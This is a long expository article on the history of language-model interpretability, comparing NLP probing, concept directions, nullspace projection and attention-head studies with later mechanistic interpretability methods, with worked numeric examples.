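# Rediscovered and renamed methods in language-model interpretability, from NLP research to mechanistic interpretability

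## Two research communities and how to tell a rediscovery from an advance

Interpretability is the study of what a neural network has learned and how it arrives at its outputs. Two groups of researchers have built most of the tools for interpreting language models, the systems behind chatbots and machine translation. One group comes from natural language processing (NLP), the branch of computer science that deals with human language, and has studied the insides of neural language models since about 2016. The other, called mechanistic interpretability, began with image classifiers in 2020 and turned to language models in 2021, when the NLP group had already been publishing methods for about five years.

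Several standard tools of mechanistic interpretability closely resemble those earlier methods. Both groups have treated concepts as directions in vector space, attributed functions to individual attention heads, read intermediate predictions from a model's middle layers, and swapped internal states between runs to see what changes. Since 2023, NLP researchers have publicly complained that newcomers were reinventing their work. Whether they are right depends on the method, and judging that takes some knowledge of a model's internals.

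### From a sentence to a prediction

Nearly all current language models are transformers, an architecture introduced in 2017. Suppose one receives "The keys to the cabinet" and has to predict the next word. It should favor "are" over "is" because the subject is "keys", even though the nearest noun, "cabinet", is singular.

The model first splits the text into tokens, which are word pieces from a fixed vocabulary. Common words like these are usually one token each, so there are five. The model then looks up each token's vector (a list of numbers) in an embedding matrix, which holds one vector for every entry in the vocabulary. Each vector has hundreds of numbers in a small model and, according to *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021), can have tens of thousands in a large one.

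The five vectors then pass through a stack of layers (GPT-3, OpenAI's model of 2020, has 96), and each layer adds something to each vector. Rai, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models*, write this as

$$h_i^l = h_i^{l-1} + a_i^l + f_i^l$$

where $h_i^l$ is the vector for token $i$ after layer $l$, $a_i^l$ is what the layer's attention heads add, and $f_i^l$ is what its feed-forward part adds. The vector $h_i^l$ is the hidden state. NLP papers often call it an embedding or a representation. Elhage and colleagues preferred "residual stream", to stress that it is a running sum which every layer reads from and adds to. The most basic object in the field thus has several names for the same numbers.

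Attention heads move information between positions. A head working at the fifth position computes a query vector from the hidden state there, and a key vector from each position up to and including the fifth. It takes the dot product of the query with each key, scales the results, and applies a softmax to turn them into weights that add up to one. It then uses the weights to average a third set of vectors, the values, multiplies the average by another matrix, and adds the result to the hidden state at the fifth position. Where a head reads from and what it carries are therefore computed separately. In the example, the plural noun is at the second position and the model makes its prediction from the fifth, so one or more heads have to carry the subject's grammatical number from one to the other.

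Feed-forward layers process each position separately, applying a matrix multiplication, a simple nonlinear function, and a second matrix multiplication. They hold about two thirds of a standard transformer's parameters. They are hard to interpret, which is partly why Elhage and colleagues left them out of the toy models they studied in 2021.

After the last layer, the model multiplies the hidden state at "cabinet" by the unembedding matrix $W_U$. The product is one score, or logit, for every entry in the vocabulary, and another softmax turns the scores into probabilities. If $u_w$ is the column of $W_U$ that belongs to the word $w$, and one leaves aside a rescaling step called layer normalisation, the model ranks "are" above "is" exactly when

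$$h_5^L \cdot (u_{\text{are}} - u_{\text{is}}) > 0$$

with $L$ the last layer. Since $h_5^L$ is a sum, this product splits into a separate contribution from the original embedding, from each head and from each feed-forward layer. Several methods in both communities depend on that fact.

Much of the earlier NLP work used models other than GPT-style transformers. Recurrent networks such as the LSTM process a sentence word by word and carry a hidden state forward from each word to the next. BERT, which Google released in 2018, is a transformer, but it processes the whole sentence at once and is trained to fill in blanked-out words. A method developed for one of these models may need some adjustment to work on a GPT-style model, and it can be hard to say how much adjustment makes it a new method.

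### Information present and information used

Researchers usually use a probe to test whether the hidden state at "cabinet" encodes that the subject is plural. They run the model on many sentences, save the hidden state just before each verb, label it by whether the subject is singular or plural, and train a small classifier to predict the label from the hidden state. If the classifier does well on sentences it did not see in training, the information can be read from the hidden state.

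A probe's success in recovering a property from a model's vectors does not establish that the model uses that property. Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, attributes this problem to how the two are trained. The model first learns its own task, then the probe learns a different task from the model's vectors, and the probe's score does not take the model's predictions into account. Early studies mostly assumed a connection between that score and those predictions.

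A probe can predict a property that the model never learned or doesn't need for its task. Kelly Zhang and Samuel Bowman trained probes for parts of speech on recurrent networks whose weights were still random, and the accuracy was quite high. The networks had learned nothing, but their states preserved which words were nearby. Alishahi, Chrupała and Linzen (2019) point out in *Analyzing and Interpreting Neural Networks for NLP* that the probe may have done the learning itself. Abhilasha Ravichander, Yonatan Belinkov and Eduard Hovy built training data in which a property had the same value in every example, so it couldn't help with the task. They found that a probe could still learn to predict the property from the trained model.

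Researchers can test whether a model uses a feature by changing its hidden state and watching the output. They can delete a component's contribution (ablation), push a hidden state along some direction, or replace it with the value it takes on another input. In 2018 Mario Giulianelli and colleagues used the second method to study subject–verb agreement. They trained a probe for grammatical number on a language model's hidden states, then used the probe's mistakes to nudge the states toward the right answer. The model got better at sentences designed to test agreement, while its performance on ordinary text barely changed. They concluded that probes can find features the model uses.

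In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) removed information from the hidden states instead of nudging them. They trained a linear classifier for a property such as part of speech, projected the hidden states to remove the direction the classifier relied on, and repeated this with new classifiers. If the model depended on the property, its word predictions should get worse. They found that a probe's accuracy was not correlated with how much worse the predictions became. A probe can find something the model uses, but high accuracy doesn't guarantee that it has. These conclusions are compatible, although Belinkov presents them as contrary.

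Interventions also have pitfalls. Deleting several directions from a vector does some damage whichever directions are chosen, so Elazar and colleagues also deleted the same number of random directions for comparison. *Probing for the Usage of Grammatical Number* (2022) calls for a task that a model can solve only by using the property in question, because otherwise an unchanged output means little. According to *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?* (2024), earlier criticism of removal methods tested whether a model could be retrained to use the property, when the question is whether it already does. These issues remain unsettled. *Response-Relevant Information Is Not Sufficient for Neural Training-State Equivalence* (2026) extends the same distinction from a model's outputs to how a network responds to further training.

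Even a clean intervention supports only a limited claim. If adding a vector changes "are" to "is", the vector affects the verb, but the experiment doesn't show which attention heads carried the grammatical number over from "keys". *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) argues more generally that changing a behaviour is much weaker evidence than identifying the mechanism behind it. A later paper may still deserve credit for a new result if it is the first to intervene on a known direction.

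### Where the two communities came from

People looked inside neural networks long before either community existed. In 1991, Jeffrey Elman applied principal component analysis, which finds the main axes of variation in data, to the hidden states of a small recurrent network as it read sentences. *Analysis Methods in Neural Language Processing* (Belinkov and Glass, 2018) therefore includes a historical note on such studies.

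The later wave had a practical motive. Neural translation systems lacked the linguistic structure built into the systems they replaced. In 2016 Xing Shi, Inkit Padhi and Kevin Knight asked what syntax a neural translation system had learned on its own, and how much. Belinkov and Glass describe much of the field as a search inside networks for the linguistic concepts that engineers used to supply by hand.

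The work soon had a venue, when Alishahi and colleagues held the first BlackboxNLP workshop at one of the main NLP conferences in October 2018. It drew 75 submissions, and more than 600 people signed up. The agreement study by Giulianelli and colleagues won the best paper award. Two years later, the field's professional body, the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL), gave interpretability its own track at its main conference. In *Mechanistic?*, Saphra and Wiegreffe (2024) describe this as a sign of mainstream success.

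Mechanistic interpretability started outside NLP. In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) set out a research programme for the image classifier InceptionV1. They proposed that the basic units of a network are features, which correspond to directions; that weights connect features into circuits; and that similar features and circuits turn up in different models. One of their examples is a group of neurons that respond to curves. The weights into such a neuron from cruder curve detectors in an earlier layer are arranged in a curve, which shows how the network builds the detector. As a check, they set all the weights by hand, based on their understanding of the circuit, and got neurons that behaved much like the originals. They acknowledged that others had suggested similar claims about features and their recurrence across models.

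Saphra and Wiegreffe credit Chris Olah with the term "mechanistic interpretability" and place its first public use in the series of articles that began with *Zoom In*, although that essay uses the phrase "mechanistic implementations of neurons" and not the term itself. Olah has since explained the choice. At the time, interpretability in computer vision mostly meant saliency maps, which highlight the pixels that count most toward a classification, and people were losing confidence in them. A senior colleague at Google Brain had dismissed all of interpretability because of them, and Olah thought a new name might persuade people like that to reconsider.

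The contrast was real in vision but much weaker for text, because NLP researchers had borrowed saliency methods only occasionally and worked mainly with probes, attention patterns, individual neurons and the geometry of vectors. Saphra and Wiegreffe conclude that mechanistic interpretability in language directly continued existing work. Their judgement deserves some caution because both come from the NLP side.

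Elhage, Olah and colleagues, by then at Anthropic, brought the programme to language models in a December 2021 paper. They aimed to reverse-engineer a transformer's computations, as a programmer might recover readable source code from a compiled program. They wrote that no comparable project existed for language models, but in their section on related work they discussed earlier studies of attention heads, pointed to a review of the research on BERT, and said that most of their mathematical observations were not new. They said the main difference from earlier attention studies was their goal of explaining the computation completely, where others had described attention patterns.

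Afterwards the two groups mostly read different things. According to Saphra and Wiegreffe, most mechanistic research until mid-2023 appeared on blogs and forums such as LessWrong, in chat groups and at invitation-only workshops. Many of the people doing it came from outside NLP, or even outside machine learning, because they feared that language models posed an existential risk. Many NLP researchers did not know this community existed. Saphra and Wiegreffe therefore assign a paper to one community or the other by the background of its lead authors, which is sensible when the methods overlap so much. The label "mechanistic" would be a poor guide because it is now also used more broadly. Kowalska and Kwaśnicka (2025), in *Unboxing the Black Box*, observe that probing, which is older than the term, now often counts as a mechanistic method.

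### Three questions and four outcomes

To check whether an earlier and a later method compute the same quantity, one has to ignore their names and write both out as procedures, specifying which hidden states they use, at which layer and position, what operation they apply, and what number they produce. Alishahi and colleagues found four names for the probe within NLP alone (auxiliary task, diagnostic classifier, probing and decoding), all referring to the same procedure. Different procedures can also share a name. Setting a head's output to zero and replacing it with its output on another sentence may both be called "removing" the head, but they measure different things.

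Researchers can draw different claims from the same measurement, so whether they make the same claim is a separate question. Probe accuracy is again an example. Belinkov collects papers that took a good score as a sign of a representation's quality, others that took it to mean a property was readable or extractable, and some that took it to explain how the model does its task. Only the last claim needs an intervention to support it.

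It helps to know whether the later authors cited the earlier ones, and for what. A citation that names the earlier method as a precedent counts for more than one in a list of background reading. Dates need care because a paper may be public before a journal publishes it. *Amnesic Probing*, for instance, was public in 2020 and came out in a journal in 2021. Bibliographic databases are of limited help because they do not list the blogs and forums where much of the work appears. This partly explains why Kowalska and Kwaśnicka found only 23 publications for 2024 when they searched Web of Science for "mechanistic interpretability" together with "machine learning".

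The answers sort the cases into four outcomes.

| Outcome | Quantity | Claim | Citation of the earlier work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same method found again | Same | Usually the same | Absent |
| Known method renamed | Same | Usually the same | Present or absent |
| Known method extended | Earlier one, changed or combined with something else | Goes further | Present or absent |
| New method, old finding | Different | Same | Present or absent |

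The first two rows can overlap, since people who rediscover a method usually give it their own name. An extension is easier to recognise. For example, sparse autoencoders, networks that break hidden states down into many features of which only a few are active at once, build on decades of research on sparse coding, as Barez and colleagues note. An example of the last row comes from within NLP, at the 2018 workshop. Naomi Saphra and Adam Lopez trained separate networks to tag words, one by part of speech, and measured how closely those networks' activations correlated with the language model's. This gave them a new way, without a probe, to find information that probes had already found, and it also let them track when the model acquired that information during training.

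Authors may know of earlier work and still not cite it. They may think the point is too well known to need a reference, cite a survey instead of the original papers, or write for a forum where nobody expects a literature review. Elhage and colleagues, for example, found no source for certain mathematical facts but assumed that other researchers already knew them. Whatever the reason, the omission still harms readers, because those who never hear of the earlier probing papers will not hear of the random-network result either.

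Similarity also doesn't prove borrowing. Guillaume Alain and Yoshua Bengio proposed probes for vision models in 2016, at about the time several NLP groups were arriving at the same idea, and Belinkov treats the two as concurrent. There are only a few things to do with a transformer's hidden state: read it, train a classifier on it, delete part of it, shift it or swap it. Two groups trying these on the same kind of model would eventually arrive at the same methods without any contact. Showing that one group took a method from the other requires more direct evidence, such as a citation, an acknowledgement or a statement from the people involved.

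## 2013 to 2021: Concepts as directions in word vectors and probes

### Arithmetic on word vectors

A word vector, or word embedding, represents a word with the same numbers in every sentence. Word vectors come from training a network to predict words from their neighbours, so words that occur in similar surroundings get similar vectors. Mikolov, Yih and Zweig (2013), in *Linguistic Regularities in Continuous Space Word Representations*, reported that pairs of words with the same relation had roughly the same difference between their vectors. For example, subtracting the vector for "man" from the vector for "king" and adding the vector for "woman" gives a vector very close to the one for "queen". The same method correctly answered almost 40% of a set of grammatical analogy questions.

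The vectors in that study came from language models that were slow to train. Mikolov, Corrado and colleagues (2013), in *Efficient Estimation of Word Representations in Vector Space*, removed the networks' hidden layer, which let them train on billions of words, and released the code as word2vec. They also wrote a larger test, with 8,869 questions about meaning and 10,675 about grammar. To answer "big is to biggest as small is to what?", they computed

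$$x = v_{\text{biggest}} - v_{\text{big}} + v_{\text{small}}$$

and looked for the word whose vector made the smallest angle with $x$. Their best model got 65.6% of the questions right, counting only exact matches. When they averaged the offsets of ten example pairs instead of using one, accuracy rose by about 10 percentage points.

The search skips the words that appear in the question. Without this exclusion, it would return the starting word, here "small", for many questions, because that word's vector is the nearest to $x$. The offset therefore often points in the right direction but doesn't reach the answer. Saphra and Wiegreffe trace the idea to research on word meaning from about 2009 onwards, which used vectors computed by factorising large tables of word counts.

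Ten years later, Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2023), in *Language Models Implement Simple Word2Vec-style Vector Arithmetic*, found similar arithmetic inside transformers. They took the vector that a feed-forward layer of GPT-2 Medium added when the model answered "Warsaw" for Poland, and inserted it while the model processed a meaningless text that repeated the word "China". This moved "Beijing" up the model's ranking of possible next words. Across all countries, the right capital reached first place only 21.3% of the time. The effect appeared only for relations with one answer per word, where word-vector analogies also work best.

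### The gender direction

The offset between "man" and "woman" also reflects stereotypes about occupations, as well as grammar and family relations. In *Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker?*, Bolukbasi, Chang and colleagues (2016) found the analogy in their title in 300-dimensional word2vec vectors trained on Google News. They also projected the vectors for occupation names onto the difference between "she" and "he". The positions correlated with crowd workers' ratings of how stereotyped each job was (a rank correlation of 0.51).

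One pair of words gives a noisy direction because words have several senses. "Man" is also a verb, and one can "grandfather" a regulation. Bolukbasi and colleagues therefore used ten pairs, among them she–he, daughter–son and Mary–John. They took the difference within each pair and applied principal component analysis to the ten differences. A single component explained most of the variation, and they called its unit vector $g$ the gender direction. To remove it from a word that ought to be neutral, such as "nurse", they computed

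$$w' = \frac{w - (w \cdot g)\,g}{\lVert w - (w \cdot g)\,g \rVert}$$

The dot product $w \cdot g$ measures how far the word vector extends along the gender direction. The numerator subtracts that much of $g$, and the denominator rescales the result to length one. Words that are gendered by definition, such as "grandmother" and "grandfather", kept their gender component, but a further step adjusted each pair so that both words were equally far from any given neutral word.

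Crowd workers judged 19% of the 150 strongest she–he analogies to be stereotypes before the change and 6% afterwards. Scores on standard tests of word similarity and analogy stayed almost the same. Bolukbasi and colleagues credit Ben Schmidt with independently noticing the bias and proposing to delete several gender dimensions. Schmidt had published this in a blog post in October 2015, about nine months before their paper.

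### A worked example

The same few operations recur throughout this history, and a two-dimensional example is enough to show them. Suppose each hidden state had only two numbers. The table below gives invented states for four sentences, each taken just before the verb.

| Subject | State $h$ | Projection $h \cdot v$ | State after removing $v$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plural | (3, 5) | 5.8 | (−0.48, 0.36) |
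| Plural | (5, 5) | 7.0 | (0.80, −0.60) |
| Singular | (0, 2) | 1.6 | (−0.96, 0.72) |
| Singular | (2, 0) | 1.2 | (1.28, −0.96) |

The plural states average (4, 5) and the singular ones (1, 1). The difference between the means is (3, 4), which has length 5, so the unit vector in that direction is $v$ = (0.6, 0.8). Projecting the first state onto $v$ gives 3 × 0.6 + 5 × 0.8 = 5.8. Both plural states score above 3.9, the halfway point between the class averages, and both singular states score below it, so this score is enough to tell whether the subject is singular or plural.

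Subtracting $(h \cdot v)\,v$ from each state erases the direction. The two classes then have the same average, and all four states lie on one line, with the plural states between the singular ones. A single cut-off on that line can no longer separate the classes, but a rule with two cut-offs can, so some information survives in a form that a linear classifier can't fully use.

We can also add the direction (3, 4) to the singular state (0, 2), which gives (3, 6). The projection is then 6.6, well inside the plural range. Researchers in the 2020s would call (3, 4) a steering vector.

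The offset in a word-vector analogy is a difference of class means with one word in each class. Mikolov and colleagues averaged the offsets of ten pairs, which gives exactly the difference between the mean of the ten first words and the mean of the ten second words. The gender direction comes from a similar method, principal component analysis, which picks the axis along which the pairs differ most.

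### Directions from trained classifiers

A linear probe learns its direction through training. For two classes, it predicts "plural" when $w \cdot h + b > 0$, where $h$ is the hidden state, $w$ is a vector of learned weights and $b$ is a constant. The weights therefore define a direction in the space of hidden states, which can differ from the difference of means. In the example, the linear classifier that leaves the widest gap between the classes has weights in the direction (1, 1), about eight degrees from the difference of means, (3, 4).

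According to *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019), researchers first trained such classifiers on word vectors, in 2015, to extract properties like gender, tense and number. Within a year, several groups were applying them to the middle layers of networks. Alain and Bengio (2016) did this for image classifiers in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*. At each layer, they trained a separate linear classifier to predict what the picture showed, without changing the network. In the image classifier ResNet-50, the probe's error was 99% on the raw pixels, 94% after the first block of layers and 31% after the last, and it fell at almost every step between.

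Later layers can't contain more information about the picture than the pixels do, but Alain and Bengio explain that these layers make the information easier to use. A photograph of a lion printed as raw computer code contains everything the photograph does, but a person would struggle to recognise the lion from it. A probe therefore measures how easily a linear classifier can extract a property, not how much information there is.

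The same paper contains an early warning that a probe can perform well even on an untrained network. In a small network for recognising handwritten digits, the random layers cut the probe's error from 8% to 2% before any training. Zhang and Bowman later found a similar effect for language, using random recurrent networks.

Sometimes a concept's direction coincides with a single neuron. In *Learning to Generate Reviews and Discovering Sentiment*, Radford, Jozefowicz and Sutskever (2017) trained a recurrent network at OpenAI to predict the next byte in 82 million Amazon product reviews. They then fitted a linear classifier for positive and negative sentiment to the network's 4,096 units, with a penalty that favoured using only a few of them. The classifier relied almost entirely on one unit. A threshold on that unit alone classified film reviews with 92.30% accuracy, compared with 92.88% for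 all 4,096 units.

They also held the unit at +1 to make the network write positive reviews and at −1 to make it write negative ones, though the negative ones sometimes included positive sentences. In terms of the worked example, their direction was (1, 0). Later work found many neurons that respond to several unrelated things, a problem that sparse autoencoders address by looking for directions instead of neurons.

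### Measuring how much a concept counts

A probe can show that an image classifier's layers contain information about stripes, but not whether stripes affect the answer "zebra". *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues, 2017) proposed a way to measure that effect. The user collects pictures of the concept, such as striped objects, and a set of random pictures, then trains a linear classifier on one layer's activations to distinguish the two sets. The "concept activation vector" $v_C$ is perpendicular to the classifier's boundary and points toward the striped side.

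The next step asks how the score for "zebra" would change if the activations moved slightly in that direction. With $f(x)$ for the layer's activations on picture $x$ and $z_k$ for the logit of class $k$, the answer is the directional derivative

$$S(x) = \nabla z_k(f(x)) \cdot v_C$$

The final score is the fraction of zebra pictures for which $S(x)$ is positive. Any two sets of pictures, even random ones, yield a vector, so Kim and colleagues typically repeated the training 500 times with different random pictures. They kept a result only if the scores differed consistently from one half. With this check, they rejected a spurious result in which dots seemed to matter for zebras.

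Their best evidence comes from a test with a known answer. They trained four networks on pictures with captions written into them, using a different rate of wrong captions for each network. They then removed the captions to see whether each network relied on the picture or the text. The concept scores closely matched the results. Fifty people who looked at saliency maps of the same networks identified the more important element only 52% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

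This went beyond a probe because the score depends on the model's output. But the score only predicts the effect of very small changes along the vector, and a large change could have a different effect. Kim and colleagues worked only with images, but they cited both the word-vector research and Alain and Bengio's probes as precedents. They also thanked Chris Olah, among others, for the use of image-generation code, so people on both sides of the later divide were in contact before the term "mechanistic interpretability" existed.

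### Using a probe to correct a verb

*Under the Hood* (Giulianelli, Harding and colleagues, 2018), a study of subject–verb agreement, was the clearest early intervention along a learned direction in NLP. It used an existing two-layer LSTM language model and a test of 410 English sentences with at least three words between subject and verb. Most of the sentences were nonsense, made by replacing words with random ones of the same grammatical type so that the model could not rely on meaning. The model preferred the correct verb form in 78.1% of the original sentences and 70.7% of the nonsense ones.

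They first used probes to find where the model's errors began. A probe on the upper layer's memory cell (the part of an LSTM that stores information over time) recovered the subject's number with 91% accuracy on average for sentences the model got right, and 65% for sentences it got wrong. The gap began at the subject, before any distracting noun had appeared. Probes trained at the subject also worked poorly on the states a few words later, which suggests that the network changed how it represented this information. A concept's direction can therefore change from one position in a sentence to the next.

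To intervene, they stopped the network just after the subject, asked the probe for its prediction and compared it with the correct answer. They then moved the state a little in whichever direction reduced the probe's error, and let the network carry on. For a logistic probe, which turns $w \cdot h + b$ into a probability $p$ of "plural", the rule comes to

$$h' = h - \eta\,(p - y)\,w$$

where $y$ is 1 for a plural subject and 0 for a singular one, and $\eta$ is the step size, which they set at 0.5. If the subject is plural and the probe gives that a probability of only 0.3, the state moves by 0.35 times $w$. If the probe is already right and confident, the state hardly moves. The intervention adds a multiple of the probe's own direction, with the amount adjusted to each sentence.

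One of their examples begins "An official estimate issued in 2003". The unmodified model gave "suggest" a slightly higher probability than "suggests", and after the correction it gave "suggests" a clearly higher probability. Over the whole test, accuracy rose from 78.1% to 85.4% on the original sentences and from 70.7% to 75.6% on the nonsense ones. The probe's accuracy also stayed higher at later words, although the researchers had changed the state only once.

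Giulianelli and colleagues presented this partly as a way to improve language models, which is optimistic because the procedure needs the right answer for every sentence. It is more convincing as a causal test, although some errors remained. If the probe had found a pattern that the network did not use, pushing the activations along the probe's direction would not be expected to fix so many verbs.

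### Has the probe learned the task itself?

By 2019 NLP researchers were reporting high probe accuracies for many linguistic properties, often with small neural networks instead of linear classifiers. Hewitt and Liang worried that the probes were learning the task themselves. This risk is especially high in part-of-speech tagging, because a probe that can identify each word could memorise its usual tag.

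Hewitt and Liang measured the risk that a probe memorises labels with what they called control tasks. They randomly assigned each word in the vocabulary one of the 45 part-of-speech tags and kept that tag in every sentence, so "cat" might always be tagged as an adverb. Because the tags are random, a probe can do well only by recognising words and memorising their labels. Hewitt and Liang defined a probe's "selectivity" as its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

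They tried this on ELMo, a 2018 system that uses two layers of recurrent networks to give each word a vector that depends on its sentence. The table shows results for part-of-speech tagging.

| Probe | ELMo layer | Real tags (%) | Random tags (%) | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | First | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer | First | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| Linear | Second | 96.6 | 65.2 | 31.4 |

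The linear probe and the small neural network on the first layer predict real tags equally well. But the neural network could memorise random tags almost as well as it learned real ones, so its 97.3% accuracy on real tags is little evidence about ELMo. On the harder task of finding the word that each word grammatically depends on, the network did slightly better on the random version than on the real one.

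Selectivity also cast doubt on the common conclusion that the first layer represented parts of speech better, which researchers had drawn from its slightly higher accuracy. The second layer was more selective, and Hewitt and Liang suggested that first-layer probes were benefiting from word identity, which is easier to read there. Dropout, then the usual method for keeping probes simple, did not reliably improve selectivity. Shrinking the probe's hidden layer from 1,000 units to 10 raised selectivity from 4.5 to 16.6 with almost no loss of accuracy on the real tags.

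*Probing via Prompting* (2022) exposed a weakness in the measure. It describes a probe that works by giving a language model a prompt. This probe scored 74.48% on random tags, which should make it the least selective of those compared, although other tests had suggested otherwise. Control tasks assume that success on random labels comes from the probe alone. But the representation evidently contributes too, since in Hewitt and Liang's own earlier comparison of layers, the same linear probe memorised random tags less well from the second layer than from the first.

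Control tasks nevertheless remain in use. The 2026 survey by Barez and colleagues presents them as a baseline for probes, and *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) adapts them to current language models. Its probes predict whether moving a hidden state from a model's written-out reasoning into another run will succeed. Success also depends on the state's position in the reasoning, so the control labels test whether a probe has learned only this position. The paper brings an NLP safeguard into mechanistic work and keeps both its name and its citation.

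### Erasing a direction to see what breaks

Even a selective probe doesn't show whether the model uses the information the probe finds. One way to check is to remove that information, but this was harder than expected. In 2019 Hila Gonen and Yoav Goldberg showed that earlier methods for removing gender from word vectors had mostly hidden it. Words with a similar gender bias still clustered together afterward.

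Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020), in *Null It Out*, a group that included Gonen and Goldberg, responded with a method called iterative nullspace projection. It starts by training a linear classifier for the property. If the classifier has a single weight vector $w$, the matrix

$$P = I - \frac{w w^{\top}}{w^{\top} w}$$

removes everything the classifier relied on, because $w \cdot (Px) = 0$ for every vector $x$. Here $I$ is the identity matrix. With $w$ = (3, 4), this is the same subtraction as in the worked example. The method then trains a new classifier on the projected vectors, removes its direction as well, and continues until no new classifier does better than guessing the more common class. The final projection is the product of all the steps:

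$$P = P_m \cdots P_1 P_0$$

The example also shows why one round may not be enough. Removing the widest-gap classifier's direction, (1, 1), leaves the plural states with an average of (−0.5, 0.5) and the singular states with an average of (0, 0). These averages still differ, so a second classifier can use the difference to help tell plural from singular.

Before the procedure, a linear classifier could tell male-biased from female-biased words with 100% accuracy. After 35 rounds, its accuracy was 49.3%. Removing ten learned directions lowered accuracy to 54.4%, while removing ten differences between hand-picked pairs like "she" and "he" lowered it only to 80.7%. Gender in these vectors was spread over far more directions than the single axis identified in 2016.

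However, a small neural network could still recover gender with 85.0% accuracy after the 35 rounds. This is the two-cut-off problem from the worked example on a larger scale. Ravfogel and colleagues stated explicitly that their guarantee covered only linear classifiers. Removing 300 directions from BERT's vectors for short biographies roughly halved the gap between men and women in how often a classifier recognised their profession, but it also lowered the classifier's overall accuracy from 80.9% to 75.2%.

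Some of that damage may be avoidable. *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (2022) reports that, for removing gender from word vectors, a single projection based on the class means protects about as well against linear classifiers as 35 rounds do, and disturbs the vectors less. That projection uses the simplest direction in the worked example.

Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues then used this projection in their *Amnesic Probing* experiments. If $P$ removes a property such as part of speech from the hidden state $h$, the measure is the loss in word-prediction accuracy:

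$$\Delta = \text{Acc}(h) - \text{Acc}(Ph)$$

This loss did not correlate with probe accuracy, so ranking properties by probe accuracy does not show which ones the model relies on most.

Either result of the test can be misleading. If predictions are no worse after the erasure, the model may not use the property, or its later layers may read it from the nonlinear traces that remain. If predictions get worse, the projection may have removed other information too. Ravfogel and colleagues found that the words most affected by their gender projection in the biographies included "his", "her", "mr." and "ms.", but also some words with no apparent connection to gender.

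## 2019: What attention heads do in BERT and translation models

Researchers can study attention heads without training a probe, because the model computes how much weight each head gives to each word. In 2019 several NLP groups used these weights to work out what individual heads do, and some then removed heads to see which ones mattered.

### What an attention map shows

In symbols, the weight that a head working at position $i$ gives to position $j$, and the head's output, are

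$$\alpha_{ij} = \frac{\exp(q_i \cdot k_j / \sqrt{d})}{\sum_{l} \exp(q_i \cdot k_l / \sqrt{d})} \qquad o_i = \sum_j \alpha_{ij} v_j$$

where $q$, $k$ and $v$ are the query, key and value vectors and $d$ is the length of the keys. Suppose a head working at "cabinet" in "The keys to the cabinet" gets scaled scores of 0, 3, 0, 0 and 1 for the five words. The softmax turns these into a weight of about 78% on "keys", 11% on "cabinet" itself and 4% on each of the others. The head's output is then mostly the value vector of "keys".

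An attention map is the table of weights $\alpha_{ij}$ for one head and one sentence. Each row shows how much one position attends to each position, and its weights sum to one. In GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model, a row covers only the attending position and those before it, while in BERT and in the encoder of a translation model (the part that reads the source sentence) it covers the whole sentence.

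The attention map doesn't show the value vectors, and a position with a large weight but a tiny value vector adds almost nothing to the head's output. The map also doesn't show what information each position holds. After the first layer, the hidden state at "cabinet" already contains information from other words, so a head that attends there may be collecting information about "keys".

### Heads that follow grammatical relations

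In *Analyzing Multi-Head Self-Attention* (2019), Voita, Talbot and colleagues trained transformers to translate English into Russian, German and French, using 2.5 million sentence pairs per language from the WMT translation benchmark. Each encoder had six layers of eight heads. To decide which of the 48 heads to inspect, they used layer-wise relevance propagation. This method starts from the score of the word the model chose and works backward through the network, dividing credit for that score among the neurons. In each layer, a few heads received much more credit than the rest.

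Those heads had three kinds of role. Positional heads gave their highest weight to the same neighbour, either the previous or the next word, at least 90% of the time. In every model, one first-layer head attended to rare words. In a model trained on film subtitles, this head gave its highest weight to the rarest word in 66% of the sentences that contained a reasonably uncommon word. Other heads followed grammatical relations, such as the link between a verb and its object.

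To test for grammar, Voita and colleagues ran a parser on the sentences and counted how often a head's highest weight fell on the grammatically related word. Many related words are neighbours. An English adjective usually comes just before its noun, so a head that always attends to the next word would score well without tracking grammar. They therefore called a head syntactic only if it beat the best fixed-distance rule by at least 10%.

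Two other groups ran nearly the same test on BERT. *What Does BERT Look At?* (Clark, Khandelwal and colleagues, 2019) examined the 144 heads of BERT-base, the smaller standard version, on hand-parsed *Wall Street Journal* text. *Do Attention Heads in BERT Track Syntactic Dependencies?* (Htut, Phang and colleagues, 2019) examined the 384 heads of BERT-large, as well as RoBERTa, a version of BERT trained longer on more data. For each relation, the table gives the accuracy of the best head, then that of the best fixed-distance rule.

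| Relation | Voita and colleagues, English–Russian (%) | Clark and colleagues, BERT-base (%) | Htut and colleagues, BERT-large (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct object | 78 / 41 | 86.8 / 40.0 | 86.4 / 40.5 |
| Subject | 52 / 35 | 58.5 / 45.5 | 60.7 / 40.4 |
| Adjective | 82 / 72 | 75.6 / 68.3 | 84.0 / 78.7 |
| Adverb | 52 / 46 | 48.8 / 40.2 | 62.6 / 57.6 |

The columns aren't strictly comparable because the texts and scoring rules differ, but they show that some heads find direct objects far better than guessing a word at a fixed distance would, while the gains for adjectives and adverbs are small. Picking the best of several hundred heads could produce a high score by luck. Htut and colleagues controlled for this with a BERT-large with random weights, whose best head found only 12.9% of objects.

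Clark and colleagues also found a head that links mentions of the same person or thing. For 65% of the mentions they tested, the head's highest weight was on a correct earlier mention. Picking the nearest earlier mention with the same main word was right 52% of the time, and a simple rule-based system was right 69% of the time.

No single head did well at grammar as a whole. The best one in BERT-base linked 34.5% of words correctly, compared with 26.3% for always choosing the next word. Htut and colleagues also built a complete parse tree from each head's weights. These trees were only slightly better than a trivial tree in which each word attaches to its neighbour, even though the method was given the sentence's correct root. They concluded that some BERT heads specialise in particular grammatical relations but none handles grammar as a whole, and that attention weights may show only a small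 part of the syntax BERT has learned.

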